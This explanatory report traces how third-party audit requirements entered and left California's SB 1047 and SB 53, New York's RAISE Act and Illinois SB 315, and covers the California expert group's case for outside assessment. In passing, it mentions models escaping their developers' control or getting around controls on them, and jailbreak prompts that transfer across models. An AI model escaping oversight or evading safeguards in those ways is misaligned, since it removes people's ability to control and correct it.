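# Mandatory Third-Party Audits in US State Frontier AI Bills: Why SB 53 and the RAISE Act Dropped Them

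## What a third-party audit is, and which bills proposed one

A third-party audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) developer is a check by an outside person or firm on whether the developer has done what the law or its own published safety plan requires. Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in three US states wrote bills to require such audits of the companies building the most powerful AI models. The earliest was California's Senate Bill (SB) 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Two 2025 bills, SB 53 in California and the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in New York, each contained an audit requirement for some months but became law without it. Illinois then enacted an audit requirement in July 2026, which Capitol News Illinois described as the first of its kind in the nation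 (Dougherty, 2026).

### Frontier models and safety frameworks

All four bills concern frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the most capable foundation models, which are general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can support many applications. Its examples from March 2025 came from eight companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent in China. Newer models have since replaced those examples, but the list gives a fair idea of how few companies build frontier models.

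The bills identify the most capable models by the amount of computation used to train them, because "most capable" is too vague for a statute. They share a threshold of 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) for training, the process of adjusting a model's internal numbers, called weights. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act added a cost test of $100 million. The operation count is an imperfect measure of capability, since a company that gets strong results from less computing falls below the threshold. New York's drafters tried to close part of that gap by also covering models made through knowledge distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one or from its output.

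The document at the center of these bills is the safety framework, the developer's written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act call it a "safety and security protocol", and later laws a "frontier AI framework". What counts as catastrophic varies a little. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the text that the state Senate passed in May 2026, covers foreseeable risks of a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

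- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

The same Illinois text requires a framework to address ten topics. A developer must explain how it sets the capability thresholds beyond which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it assesses models against them, which safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews all this before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also describe how it uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering, responds to safety incidents, and handles internal governance. The remaining topics are the use of recognized standards, the conditions for updating the framework, and the risks of the developer's internal use of its models, including the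 risk that a model gets around the controls on it.

A developer keeps wide freedom over what it promises under each heading. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, noted that the bill set no specific standards for these plans and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. This freedom matters for auditing because nobody can verify a promise to take "appropriate" steps. The California Legislature addressed this problem in SB 1047 by requiring developers to state their requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as introduced, had a similar provision.

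### Auditing a company and evaluating a model

A model evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Suppose a company says in its framework that it will test every new model for bioweapons assistance before release, and that it will add safeguards before releasing any model that gives more help than a stated level. An evaluator might run that test by asking the model laboratory questions, or by comparing how far novices get with and without it. The result is a finding about how much help the model gives.

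A compliance audit is an outside check of whether a developer did what the law or its own safety framework requires. Working mainly from records and interviews, the auditor checks whether the company ran the test it had promised, on the version it released and before the release date. The auditor also checks whether the result reached somebody with the authority to delay the launch and, if the model crossed the stated level, whether the company added the safeguards before customers got access.

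An audit and a safety evaluation can easily reach different conclusions. A company can pass its audit and still release a dangerous model if its framework promises very little. If it skips a test it promised, it fails the audit even if the model later proves harmless. Auditors also need some of an evaluator's knowledge, because a company may have run a test that matches the promised one in name but is too weak to detect anything.

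How much an auditor must judge the model itself depends on what the law requires the audit to cover. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act both prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of grave harm, and both required the audit to cover the whole section containing that prohibition. An auditor probably could not certify compliance with that prohibition without forming some view of the model, whereas an audit limited to the company's own framework would require less of that judgment.

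Illinois covers evaluation and auditing in separate provisions. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must disclose how far "third-party evaluators" took part in assessing the risks. A different subsection requires an annual audit. New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes the disclosure duty but not the audit. The difference matters because a developer can satisfy a disclosure duty by reporting that no outsider took part. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), described the Illinois requirement as a move from documenting how a company manages AI risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. Cooley compared it with audit requirements in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and in South Carolina's design code for services that children use.

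### First, second and third parties

Either kind of check can be done by the developer itself, by a paid contractor, or by an assessor with no commercial tie to the developer. Bommasani and colleagues call these first-party, second-party and third-party assessments, and they attribute the value of third parties partly to "a lack of commercial and contractual entanglement" with developers.

In the bioweapons example, the company's biosecurity team would be a first party, and a testing firm it hired would be a second party. A university group that chose to test the released model and paid for the work itself would be a third party.

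Legislators use "third party" more loosely. Every audit clause discussed here has the developer "retain" its auditor, which in the stricter vocabulary makes the auditor a second party. A 2026 New York bill defines a "third party verifier" as someone whom the developer retains, contracts or otherwise engages to verify compliance and who is not an affiliate of the developer. Financial auditing is a precedent for this usage. Companies pay the accounting firms that examine their books, and the law still treats those firms as independent, subject to rules on conflicts of interest. Under similar rules in Illinois, neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. Even so, the developer pays the auditor, which puts the auditor in a quite different position from a researcher who has no contract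 with the developer.

### What an audit mandate has to settle

Anyone who drafts an audit mandate has at least six matters to decide:

- which companies it covers
- what the auditor checks, and against what standard
- who may act as auditor
- what the auditor may see
- who reads the report
- what happens after a bad one

A bill's main duties fall on companies that meet its definition of a large developer. The first RAISE Act based its definition mainly on spending, and a company qualified once it had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models. Illinois instead uses revenue, with a threshold of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Outsiders can establish a company's revenue more easily than its spending on computing power, and a revenue test exempts small firms. However, it can also exempt a well-funded start-up that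 trains a very powerful model before earning much revenue.

An audit "standard" can mean the rules the company must follow or the method the auditor must follow. The audit that a California committee proposed for SB 53 would have tested compliance with the developer's own protocol, which is narrower than the full list of statutory duties in SB 1047. SB 1047 directed auditors to follow a method set by a state agency's regulations, whereas the first version of the RAISE Act required only "best practices". The Illinois General Assembly chose "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such phrases work well in a profession with settled rules, but without those rules the auditor and the client have to decide between them what a proper audit involves.

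Stricter rules on who may audit make a weak or captive auditor less likely, but they also shrink a pool of candidates that many people already consider too small. Illinois bans financial ties and requires demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The first version of the RAISE Act had no comparable qualifications.

What an audit can find depends on what the auditor is allowed to see. In the bioweapons case, an auditor who saw only the published framework and a summary of results could not tell which version of the model the company had tested, or when. SB 1047, the first RAISE Act and the Illinois bill all entitle the auditor to unredacted material, but the Illinois bill lets developers attach security conditions, such as banning auditors from copying documents or requiring them to read documents on company premises.

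All three texts require the developer to publish a redacted copy of the audit report and send a redacted copy to the state attorney general. Under SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, the attorney general could also obtain the full report on request. The Illinois Senate's text gives state officials access to the report only "with redactions".

None of these audit clauses makes a bad report grounds for halting a release. Instead, a bad report puts pressure on the company through publicity and because the attorney general could use it as a lead for a lawsuit. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, violations of the Illinois law carry civil penalties of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million thereafter. The first version of the RAISE Act capped penalties at 5 percent of the company's spending on computing power for a first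 violation and 15 percent for later ones. SB 1047 also set penalties for auditors who committed reckless or intentional violations.

### The four bills

| Bill | Audit clause at introduction | At final passage | At signature or veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | No (February 2024) | Yes (August 2024) | Yes; vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | No (January 2025) | No (September 2025) | No; signed September 2025 |
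| RAISE Act (New York) | Yes (March 2025) | No (June 2025) | No; signed December 2025 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Probably not (January 2025) | Yes (May 2026) | Yes; signed July 2026 |

Amendments in June 2024 added the audit clause to SB 1047, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, according to Tech Policy Press's legislative tracker, with the clause still in it.

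The three columns omit the important stage in SB 53's history. The July 8, 2025 text had no audit requirement. For its July 16 hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed requiring annual audits starting in 2030, but the clause was gone by the time the legislature passed the bill in September.

New York's bill included an audit requirement from the start. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was introduced to New York* lists independent audits among the provisions of the Assembly bill of March 5, 2025, and the Senate version followed on March 27. Both chambers passed the bill on June 12, according to Open States, but the final version they passed, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had no audit clause. The bill was enacted on December 19, according to AGORA's *New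 York A6453 (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed it on the understanding that the legislature would then pass agreed changes, a New York practice called chapter amendment. Those changes replaced most of the text and did not restore the audit requirement.

The entry for the Illinois bill as introduced is uncertain. BillTrack50's *IL SB0315* dates the bill to January 24, 2025 and still shows the short title "BUSINESS-TECH", the type of label Illinois legislators give placeholder bills, so the original text probably had nothing to do with AI. The enacted law requires audits starting January 1, 2028, and none of these four bills requires a developer to undergo one before then.

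## How the annual audit in SB 1047 would have worked

SB 1047 would have required audits starting January 1, 2026, two years before the similar requirement in Illinois takes effect. The California Legislature put the whole audit requirement in one subdivision, section 22603(e), and left the detailed rules to a state agency.

### The clause step by step

From the start date, SB 1047 would have required every developer of a frontier model to "annually retain" a third-party auditor to independently audit its compliance. The auditor would have had to follow "best practices for auditors" and regulations from the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency. The auditor's right to unredacted materials plainly covers documents such as the full safety framework and the test records. It is less clear whether the right covers the model itself or interviews with staff, because the clause mentions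 neither. An auditor who wanted to repeat a test or question the person who approved a release might have had to negotiate for that in the contract.

The audit report had four required parts:

- a detailed assessment of the steps the developer had taken to comply
- any instances of noncompliance, with any recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it had put senior people in charge of compliance and given them real authority
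- the signature of the lead auditor, certifying the results

The developer would then have had to keep an unredacted copy of the report for as long as the model remained available to the public, plus five years. In the copy for the public and the attorney general, it could have redacted only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets, or information that state or federal law makes confidential. If the attorney general asked for the full report, that copy would have been exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist or competitor could not have obtained it with a records request.

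The audit clause set no deadline for finishing the audit or publishing the report, although the same section set firm deadlines for other duties, such as 72 hours for reporting a safety incident. The clause also did not require developers to follow the auditor's recommendations.

### What the auditor had to examine

The audit had to cover all the duties in section 22603, which begin before training and continue while the model is in use. It would not have covered the bill's whistleblower protections or its rules for operators of large computing clusters, which are in other sections. Some of the duties in section 22603 are much easier to check than others.

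| Duty in section 22603 | What an auditor would have to do |
|---|---|
| Publish changes to the safety framework within 30 days | Compare dates |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Compare the incident log with the reports sent |
| Carry out the safety framework as written | Compare records with the framework |
| Record tests in enough detail for others to replicate them | Read the records, or repeat a test |
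| Take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place | Judge whether the safeguards are good enough |
| Not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Form a view of the model |

The bill defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes by a model; or other harms of similar severity.

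The difficulty lies in the last two rows. Reasonable care is a standard from tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, wrote an overview of the August 2024 amendments. His *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains reasonable care as the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Courts usually apply that test after an injury, when they know what went wrong, but an auditor under SB 1047 would have had to apply it in advance, to disasters that had never happened.

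The California Legislature did list four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety framework
- how faithfully it followed the framework
- how the framework compared with those of developers of comparably powerful models
- the rigor with which it investigated and managed risks

The four considerations provide only limited help. An auditor working for one company would normally see only the redacted frameworks of its competitors, which makes it hard to compare the company with other developers. The bill also calls the considerations "relevant but not conclusive", so a court could still find against a developer that did well on all of them.

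The broad scope kept a company from passing its audit by promising very little. SB 1047 required the framework to contain protections that would amount to reasonable care if carried out. A company that faithfully followed a weak framework would therefore still have violated the law, and the auditor was supposed to report it. But this meant that an accountant or engineer would be giving something close to a legal opinion. A cautious auditor would probably have described the safeguards at length and avoided a firm conclusion about them. The clause seems to allow this, because it requires a "detailed assessment" but not a pass-or-fail verdict.

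### Gaps and errors in the text

SB 1047 would have given the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2027, a year after the audits were to begin, to issue binding audit rules and to publish guidance on the developers' own duties. The agency could have issued the rules sooner, but it needed approval from a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. That board would not have existed before January 2026, and the state Senate would have had to confirm five of its members. Auditors might therefore have had no official audit rules or guidance on developers' duties in the first year.

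The bill also did not define independence. Its 15 defined terms include "computing cluster" and "model weight" but not "auditor" or "independent". It did address conflicts of interest elsewhere, barring members of the Board of Frontier Models from holding a financial interest in any entity subject to the board's regulation. For auditors, the legislature left the matter to future rules, which had to ensure the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of the process. Until those rules were issued, only the general terms "independent" and "best practices" would have restricted a developer from hiring, as its auditor, the consultants who had written its safety framework.

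Two of the bill's cross-references appear to be wrong. The audit clause requires auditors to follow regulations issued under subdivision (d) of section 11547.6 of the Government Code, but that subdivision concerns the computing thresholds that define a frontier model. The audit rules are in subdivision (e). The penalty provision singles out auditors who violate paragraph (6) of the audit clause, but that paragraph requires the developer to publish the report, so an auditor could hardly violate it. The ban on knowingly making a material misrepresentation is in paragraph (7). Both mistakes were already in the bill when the California Legislature amended it on August 22, and nobody corrected them before the final votes a week later.

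The two mistakes probably would have had little effect. The rules in subdivision (e) apply by their own terms to audits under section 22603(e), regardless of what the audit clause cites. The penalty provision also covers any intentional or reckless violation of the other paragraphs in the clause, which would include a knowing misrepresentation.

Auditors would have faced penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $100,000 for any later one, with a cap of $10 million in total for related violations. This provision is also loosely drafted, because it ties the $50,000 figure to "a first violation of Section 22604", which regulates the operators of computing clusters. An auditor facing a first penalty could have argued that the bill set no amount for it.

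A more serious weakness was that a developer that never hired an auditor would usually have faced no fine. The attorney general could have sought a civil penalty for a breach of section 22603 only if the breach caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. Calvin presented this restriction as an answer to stakeholders' worries about premature enforcement. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. An auditor, by contrast, could have been liable for reckless work even if nobody came to harm. The attorney general could still have asked a court to order the developer to comply, but as Calvin noted, California courts grant such orders only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury, and a missing audit report might not meet that test.

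### One developer's first audit year

Suppose a developer starts training a frontier model in February 2026, using computing power worth $150 million. Before the run begins, it writes its safety framework, publishes a redacted version and makes its head of safety responsible for compliance. In the framework, the developer promises to test whether the model can assist with bioweapons before releasing it. The developer also promises to test a fine-tuned copy, which is one trained further on extra data, because outsiders might use fine-tuning to remove safeguards. It releases the model on September 1.

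The audit clause doesn't specify a month, so the developer waits until October to hire a firm. The state has not yet issued audit rules, and the firm develops its own method, borrowing from financial and cybersecurity audits. It reads the full framework, the test records, the incident log, and the statement of compliance that a senior executive had to sign and send to the attorney general within 30 days of the release.

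Two violations are easy to find. The developer did not follow its framework as written, because the biosecurity team tested the original model but never the fine-tuned copy. In July, the controls on who could modify the model failed badly enough to count as a safety incident, but the developer took six days to report it when the limit was 72 hours.

The firm has more trouble deciding whether the safeguards on the released model amount to reasonable care. It compares them with the redacted frameworks of three competitors, and they look similar to two and weaker than the third. It reports this comparison without deciding whether the safeguards meet the standard. The firm also notes, in the section on internal controls, that the head of safety had no power to delay the launch, and the lead auditor signs the report.

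In January 2027 the developer publishes the report with the details of the biosecurity tests blacked out, and the attorney general asks for the full version. Neither violation has hurt anyone or created an imminent threat, so the attorney general cannot seek a penalty. But if somebody fine-tuned the model in 2028 and used it in an attack, the attorney general would have a signed document showing that the developer had skipped the relevant test and had known this for more than a year. If a court found that the violation had caused the harm, the penalty for a first violation could reach $15 million, plus any damages.

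If the agency met its deadline, the auditing firm would have to follow the state's method for the developer's 2027 audit. It might have to give up the work if the new independence rules excluded it.

### How the clause entered the bill

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The early bill relied on developers to report on themselves. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed their annual certifications, according to *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version. By early June the bill mentioned outside auditors, but developers were to use them only "as appropriate", and the division was to set up an "optional" process for accrediting them.

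The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the audits mandatory at its hearing on June 18. Its amendments would have required a developer, from January 1, 2028, to get a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a frontier model. The division would have accredited auditors for three years at a time. An auditor could have held up a release by refusing to sign, which made this a far stronger check than the one in the final bill.

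The same amendments removed an exemption that had let developers avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying that a planned model would lack hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that developers could not know this before training the model. The committee added that it made little sense to exempt some models from a bill premised on the risk of all models above a certain size. It gave no comparable argument for the audits in its analysis, which only describes the change. The closest it came to a reason was quoting, at the start of the analysis, an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned that these companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

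The Legislature soon dropped the certificate. By August 19, Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) was describing a yearly audit by an auditor the developer retained, still starting on January 1, 2028. The change, which took away the auditor's power over releases, probably came on July 3, the only time the Legislature amended the bill between June 20 and the August amendments. A year later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53 still described SB 1047's audits as taking place before release, which fits the committee's own June version better than the bill that reached the governor.

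In August, Wiener's amendments removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill. Calvin attributed this to stakeholders who worried about "excessive institutional overhead". The amendments also removed accreditation, so the state would no longer have approved individual auditors. In exchange, they made the audit rules binding, where the division's guidance had been optional, made auditors liable to penalties, and gave the public access to redacted reports that would previously have gone only to the division.

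The start date for the audits also moved up two years, to January 1, 2026, a change Calvin's overview does not mention. The earlier date put the first audits ahead of the rules meant to govern them. If the audits had still begun in 2028, the state's method would have been due a year before they started.

### The debate in 2024

Supporters and opponents said little about the audit. For the June hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out arguments from three groups of supporters and two of opponents, and none of them discussed auditing. This is weak evidence that they did not care about audits, because the bill still made outside audits optional at the time.

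Some of the general objections do bear on the audit. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, objected to "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible, requirements" backed by harsh penalties. If a developer cannot tell whether it has complied, an auditor will struggle too. The later change to "reasonable care" only partly answers this complaint, because courts have long used the phrase but nobody had yet applied it to a frontier model. The other main objections were economic, and neither singled out the audit as the cause of the harm. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, predicted that the bill would entrench the largest companies, and an analysis by the consulting firm Encina Advisors (2024) suggested that California companies might be drawn to other states.

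On the other side, Calvin argued that auditing would help ensure that companies used redactions appropriately. The argument works well for safety frameworks. The public would see only the redacted framework, and the attorney general might never request the full text, but an auditor would have both versions and a duty to check that the redactions met the legal test. The argument is weaker for the audit report, which the developer would redact after the auditor had finished, so only the next year's auditor could have caught an abuse.

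### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) does not mention audits, auditors or third parties. In it, Newsom describes the bill as requiring "certain safeguards and policies" and creating the Board of Frontier Models, then objects to how the bill chose which systems to regulate.

Newsom's main complaint was that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that a law that left them out could give the public "a false sense of security". He used that phrase only about the size threshold, though it could also apply to audits, since a clean report can reassure people more than it should. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, and for applying strict standards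 to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted regulation based on empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that penalties for bad actors must be clear and enforceable. These statements don't imply support for outside audits, because a state can require safety frameworks and punish violations without them. But all of his objections would have applied equally to a version of SB 1047 with no audit clause.

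Reactions to the veto were just as general. Jennifer Barrera, head of the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have stifled innovation (CalChamber, 2024). The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development in their joint press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Legislators who wanted to try again in 2025 still did not know whether the governor would accept an audit requirement. They could expect new advice, however, because Newsom announced on the day of the veto that leading AI experts would help the state (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

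## The California expert group's case for third-party assessment

The experts Newsom enlisted after the veto formed the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of the computing college at the University of California, Berkeley. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie were the lead writers. The group published a draft on March 18, 2025, took public comments until April 8, and released the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17, about three weeks after the state Senate passed SB 53.

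Bommasani and colleagues say they argue neither for nor against any particular bill. They call their approach "trust but verify," meaning that developers know the most about their own technology, but others should be able to check their claims. Anyone who wanted Newsom to sign a new bill had an obvious reason to show that it followed his own experts' advice.

### From the draft to the final text

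The March draft already argued for outside assessment. CalMatters (2025), a California news outlet, listed the evaluation of advanced models by "an independent, outside party" among the draft's suggestions. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025), a civil liberties nonprofit, praised the draft for distinguishing third parties from second parties, who have contracts with developers, and welcomed the proposed legal protection for independent researchers. But it objected that the draft left out third-party assessments before release, and asked the group to consider how to encourage developers to give qualified outsiders early access.

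The final text has no such recommendation, but it calls for more transparency about tests before release, including how much time and access outside testers had, whether the developer paid them, and whether they were free to publish their findings.

The group made fairly small revisions on third-party assessment. It added a suggestion that states could draw on the expertise of federal AI institutions to run standardized risk evaluations. It also put more emphasis on the incentives of everyone involved in assessment, and the final text includes "third-party auditors" among the people whose incentives policy should help align.

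The expert group's final report also clarifies that its "safe harbor", a legal protection that applies when someone meets certain conditions, would protect outside researchers, and that proposals to protect AI developers are a separate matter. *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) had warned against safe harbors that limit ordinary liability for harm, calling them "a risky bet" while the size of AI risks remains uncertain.

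### The argument for outsiders

Bommasani and colleagues begin with how little developers disclose, citing the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores 14 major developers on what they publish. The average score was 47 percent for information about risks, 31 percent for measures to reduce them, and 15 percent for a model's effects once people are using it. But they argue that even full disclosure would not be enough, because developers can only disclose what they know. The technology is new and complex, and it is spreading so quickly that developers cannot find all the risks by themselves.

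The expert group then gives three advantages of third parties: scale, diversity and independence. Thousands of people are willing to test models, far more than any company employs or hires to do this. They also come from a wider range of places, backgrounds and disciplines than developers' staff, so they may notice problems that the staff would miss. And they have no commercial or contractual ties to the company.

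Of the three advantages, only independence clearly applies to compliance audits. Scale and diversity are good reasons to let many people test a model, because they help uncover problems nobody has thought of yet. They matter much less in an audit, which depends on internal records that volunteers cannot see.

Finally, the expert group expects companies to compete in a "race to the top" if they have to disclose their safety practices and outsiders verify them. Careful companies could prove that they are careful, and careless ones would attract scrutiny. The group adds that companies that can show good practice may face less risk from lawsuits.

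This is plausible, but the expert group offers no evidence that it has happened in AI. It depends on outsiders being able to compare companies, and CDT pointed out that developers test for the same capability in different ways. CDT also noted that some companies had recently cut back their voluntary transparency under competitive pressure. That suggests competition can reward secrecy when disclosure is optional, which is an argument for requiring it. The effect on lawsuits could also go either way, since a critical audit report would be useful evidence for a plaintiff.

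CDT's comments give an example of outside checking in the AI industry. Epoch AI, a research group, tested OpenAI's o3-mini model on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and got substantially different results from OpenAI's own evaluation. Differences in how the two organizations ran the test could explain the gap without either being dishonest, but the public would not have learned of it if only OpenAI had run the test. The example supports independent model evaluation more directly than it supports audits of a company's conduct.

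### The tobacco and energy cases

Bommasani and colleagues rely heavily on history, especially on two industries that hid what they knew.

By the 1950s, independent researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer, and a 1954 American Cancer Society study had found a death rate 52 percent higher among smokers. Tobacco companies confirmed the harm in their own research but publicly emphasized uncertainty and funded organizations that called for more studies. The first regulation, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packs. The companies had lobbied against anything stronger, including a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones. Lawsuits eventually exposed the companies' internal evidence. Under a 1998 settlement with 52 state and territory attorneys general, the companies had to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

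The California Report on Frontier AI Policy concludes that transparency is not enough, because companies can distort evidence that is already public, so independent verification is necessary. The history of tobacco only partly supports this. Independent researchers found early that smoking was harmful, but their work did not prevent decades of delay. The public lacked proof that the companies privately agreed with the researchers. An outsider with a right to read the companies' files could have supplied that proof, but a compliance audit would have needed a rule to audit against. An auditor who only checked whether a cigarette maker had followed its own safety plan might have found nothing wrong.

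The energy case is similar. A 1968 Stanford Research Institute report for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to rising temperatures. ExxonMobil's researchers later modeled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, according to Bommasani and colleagues, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain. In 1980 the petroleum institute published a booklet that played down climate risks, six months after the engineer John Laurmann had warned its internal task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

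"The California Report on Frontier AI Policy" argues that third-party risk assessment of fossil fuel companies could have rewarded the responsible ones and given policymakers better evidence. But it also reports that the companies' findings matched independent academic projections, so policymakers could have gotten much the same forecast from universities. As with tobacco, an outside assessor would mainly have shown that the companies did not believe their own public statements.

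Of the two, the energy case probably supports auditing better, because an auditor can find a conflict between a company's statements and its files. But the auditor would need permission to look for it, and an audit limited to a developer's safety framework might not cover what its executives tell the public about risk.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy compares AI with the tobacco and oil industries, but says this is not meant to suggest that AI companies share those industries' motives. It notes that many AI companies have published safety frameworks. Some commenters on the draft went further, arguing that AI companies are more cooperative and proactive about safety.

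The final text lends some support to this view, since it relies on the companies' own reports as evidence that risks are growing. OpenAI, for example, reported in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The tobacco companies published nothing comparable about cigarettes. Even so, a reader of a company's safety report cannot tell what the company left out, and the case for outside access depends more on this than on any assumption that companies act in bad faith.

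The expert group's report also gives three examples of successful regulation: pesticides, building codes and seat belts. None of the examples, as described, includes a private auditor hired by the regulated company. Government agencies evaluate pesticides, for instance, and California fines people who misuse them. The building code example shows that inspection is straightforward when a rule is precise. California limits the height of a stair to 7.5 inches, which anyone with a tape measure can check. Frontier AI has few rules that precise. A history of financial auditing would have been closer to what the state bills proposed, but the report does not include one.

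### What the group recommended in practice

The most concrete recommendations concern independent researchers. They can usually access a released model, online or by downloading its weights, but companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so a researcher who exposes a flaw risks losing access or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbor for such research. Bommasani and colleagues support the idea and compare it to existing protections for people who test computer security.

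They also want agreed rules for reporting flaws, including which systems researchers should assess and how much notice to give a developer before publishing. A flaw in one model may affect other companies too. Researchers have shown, for instance, that a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, can often be reused on other developers' models. The authors therefore call for channels that pass findings to everyone who may need to act, and suggest that the same channels could carry reports of harm after a model's release.

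These measures would help people study released models, but they would not give anyone a right to see a company's internal test records, which a compliance auditor needs. The paper says that sharing information only with a government agency or a "certified, credible, third-party auditor" may be appropriate in some cases, but it does not explain who would certify the auditor or when a company would have to cooperate.

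The California Report on Frontier AI Policy never calls for a compulsory annual audit. It mentions "annual third-party audits" only once, when describing bills in Illinois and New York, and neither endorses nor criticizes them. Its description of the New York bill was already out of date when the report was published, because the legislature had passed the RAISE Act without its audit clause five days earlier.

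Other passages come closer to supporting a mandate. The expert group writes that its case studies show the importance of third-party auditing. It wants incentives that make developers "create and follow through on" their stated safety practices, and a compliance audit checks whether they have done so. It also lists third-party assessment among the policies for which legislators might set thresholds, and a threshold makes most sense if the law requires something of the companies above it. But the group does not say that California should require third-party assessments, how often they should take place, or who should pay for them.

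Lawyers at the firm Covington summarized the recommendation similarly in Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), writing that the way to implement third-party risk assessments was to provide safe harbors for evaluators.

The expert group also says little about what an audit would cost. It argues that disclosure is relatively cheap because companies already produce much of the information for their own use. That reasoning does not apply to an audit, because a company must pay an outside firm to do new work.

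### Independent researchers and hired auditors

The bills' auditors differ from the third parties that Bommasani and colleagues describe in several ways.

| | Independent researcher | Auditor under the state bills |
|---|---|---|
| Source of payment | Not the developer | The developer |
| Number of people involved | Potentially thousands | Usually one firm per developer |
| Material available | Mostly released models and published documents | Unredacted internal documents |
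| Choice of what to examine | The researcher's | Largely set by law |
| Duty to do the work | None | Every year |

The California expert group calls a hired auditor a second party, so a legislator who quotes its praise of third parties to support hired auditors is citing an argument about a different kind of assessor.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy is partly responsible for the confusion, because it uses "third party" inconsistently. When it discusses aligning the incentives of "third-party auditors", it seems to mean a profession that earns its living from this work and whose clients would presumably include developers. It also notes that some people who commented on the draft used "audits" to mean third-party evaluations.

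Hired auditors have an important advantage over volunteers because the law can entitle them to confidential records, a kind of access that outsiders lacked in the tobacco and energy cases. The better argument for an audit mandate is therefore that companies know things the public does not, and someone should have the power to check. But an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. A state could reduce that problem by choosing the auditor itself and charging the developer, but none of the bills worked that way.

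### Objections from the public comments

The group received more than 60 submissions on its draft, with academia, industry and civil society groups each contributing at least a quarter. Bommasani and colleagues summarize the criticisms without naming who made them, so readers cannot tell from the summary whether a particular objection came mainly from AI companies.

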